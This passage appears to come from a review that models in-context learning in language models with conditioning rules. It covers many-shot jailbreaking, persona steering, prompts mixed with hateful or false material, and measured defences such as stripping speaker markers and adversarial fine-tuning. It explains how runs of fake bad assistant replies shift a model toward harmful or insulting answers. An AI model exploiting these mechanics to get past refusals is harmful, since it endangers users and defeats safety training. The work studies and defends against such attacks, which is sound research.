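A slow start followed by a sharp shift does not fit the plain delta rule at any fixed learning rate, because the first example produces the largest error and should therefore produce the largest change. But the last column shows that a delta learner can produce nearly the same S-shape if its responses depend steeply on its expectations. The curve's shape therefore rules out the delta rule only if the model's probability directly measures its expectations.

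The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on held-out data. These data came from runs in which the researchers had pushed the model's activations towards or away from the persona by different amounts, so the correlation does not show how well the formula predicts the effect of longer prompts. The examples within each prompt also all supported the same persona. For a mixed prompt, the formula's prediction would depend on the number of examples for and against the persona but not on their order, which conflicts with Dai and Patel's finding that order matters.

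### A conditioning model of mixed prompts

*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* applies a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule to prompts that mix useful text with inappropriate material, such as fake news or hate speech. In this version, Vᵢ is the share of the model's answer that draws on one kind of text. When the prompt gains another piece of that kind, the share changes by:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − γΣVⱼ)

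The sum covers the other kinds of text, and γ (unrelated to the γ in the belief formula) sets how much they count. The researchers use this rule to predict that an extra piece of text has more influence when its kind is rare in the prompt.

Researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2 twenty pieces of text with each question and scored the quality of its answers. Replacing one useful piece with an inappropriate one lowered the score from 74.1 to 61.9. Replacing eighteen more lowered it only to 47.8. They rotated the pieces through every position, so the results reflect the amount of bad material, not its order.

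The connection to conditioning is loose, and part of the algebra is wrong. The shares add up to 1, so the shares other than Vᵢ add up to 1 − Vᵢ. The researchers also set λ to 1, so the bracket becomes (1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ). The paper instead divides by 1 − γ. With the standard γ of 1, the correct version predicts no change, because the total already equals λ. The rule predicts a change only if γ is below 1, but lowering γ weakens the shared prediction error that explains blocking.

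The scoring could also explain some of the steep first drop. Half of the score depends on whether inappropriate material appears in the answer, and a single piece of text may be enough to make it appear.

In this experiment the first bad piece did the most damage, but in the persona experiments the first few examples had little effect. The belief formula can describe both results. Training has made the harmful personas unlikely, so the model starts on the flat part of the curve. A model with no strong reason to reject a plausible false statement would start closer to even odds, where the curve is steep. Bigelow and colleagues did find that the curve sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier for traits that models were already more willing to show.

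### Defences and their measured effects

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tests two defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The first, input sanitization, strips the user's text of the special markers that show who is speaking, so invented assistant replies look less like real ones. The second is further training on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and long runs of bad replies followed by a good one. The table shows how often two AI judges considered the model's reply appropriate after the longest run of bad examples in each test (28 or 48).

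| Test | No defence | Sanitization | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insulting the user | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Ackerman and Panickssery recount that earlier researchers found training made the bad reply less likely at the start but did not change how quickly further examples increased its probability. In their experiment, this increase disappeared in three of the four tests and slowed in the other. They attribute the difference to including sanitized attacks in the training data. Training can therefore change both a model's initial preference and how much it learns from bad examples.

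The trained model learned a new task from harmless examples as well as the original model did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But the judges more often preferred the original model's replies in ordinary long conversations. The experiment used only one small model and prompts of at most 8,192 tokens.

The training method in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* teaches a model to judge each piece of text before it answers. After this training, Qwen2 scored between 74 and 78 whether 0 or 95 per cent of the material in the prompt was inappropriate. Removing the pieces that the model itself considered inappropriate helped less. The score was 72.7 when 5 per cent of the pieces were inappropriate and about 60 when half were. The method does not use the modified Rescorla–Wagner formula in training, so its success is not evidence for the formula.

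Checking examples for mistakes is safer than relying on the model to ignore them, but checking only a small share of them may not help much. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, checking a tenth of a large set of examples recovered only 0.7 to 1.0 points of accuracy.

### Whether good examples remove a bad pattern

As in re-pairing, later good examples might replace a bad pattern, as the delta rule implies, or only outweigh it, as in retrieval by softmax attention. The evidence so far favours outweighing. Jiao and colleagues could read both the right rule and the corrupted one from activations in the middle layers, and neither clearly dominated until the late layers. Switching off a few attention heads sensitive to the corrupted example improved accuracy by up to 11 per cent in relative terms, so the models had retained useful information about the right rule.

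Bad examples can also affect a model that still gives a good reply. Dai and Patel began every example reply with the same phrase and checked whether models copied it. Llama-3.1-8B used the phrase "Answer:" in 86.9 per cent of its refusals, so it had learned from the examples even when it rejected the request. Gemma-4-31B almost never copied the phrases when it refused.

If good examples outweigh a bad pattern without removing it, the pattern could return when the context changes, as an extinguished response does in renewal. None of these studies tested this. An experiment with arbitrary labels could present examples with wrong labels under one heading, then examples with correct labels under another, and ask the same question under each heading and under a new one. If the wrong label returned only under its original heading, the later examples had not removed it.
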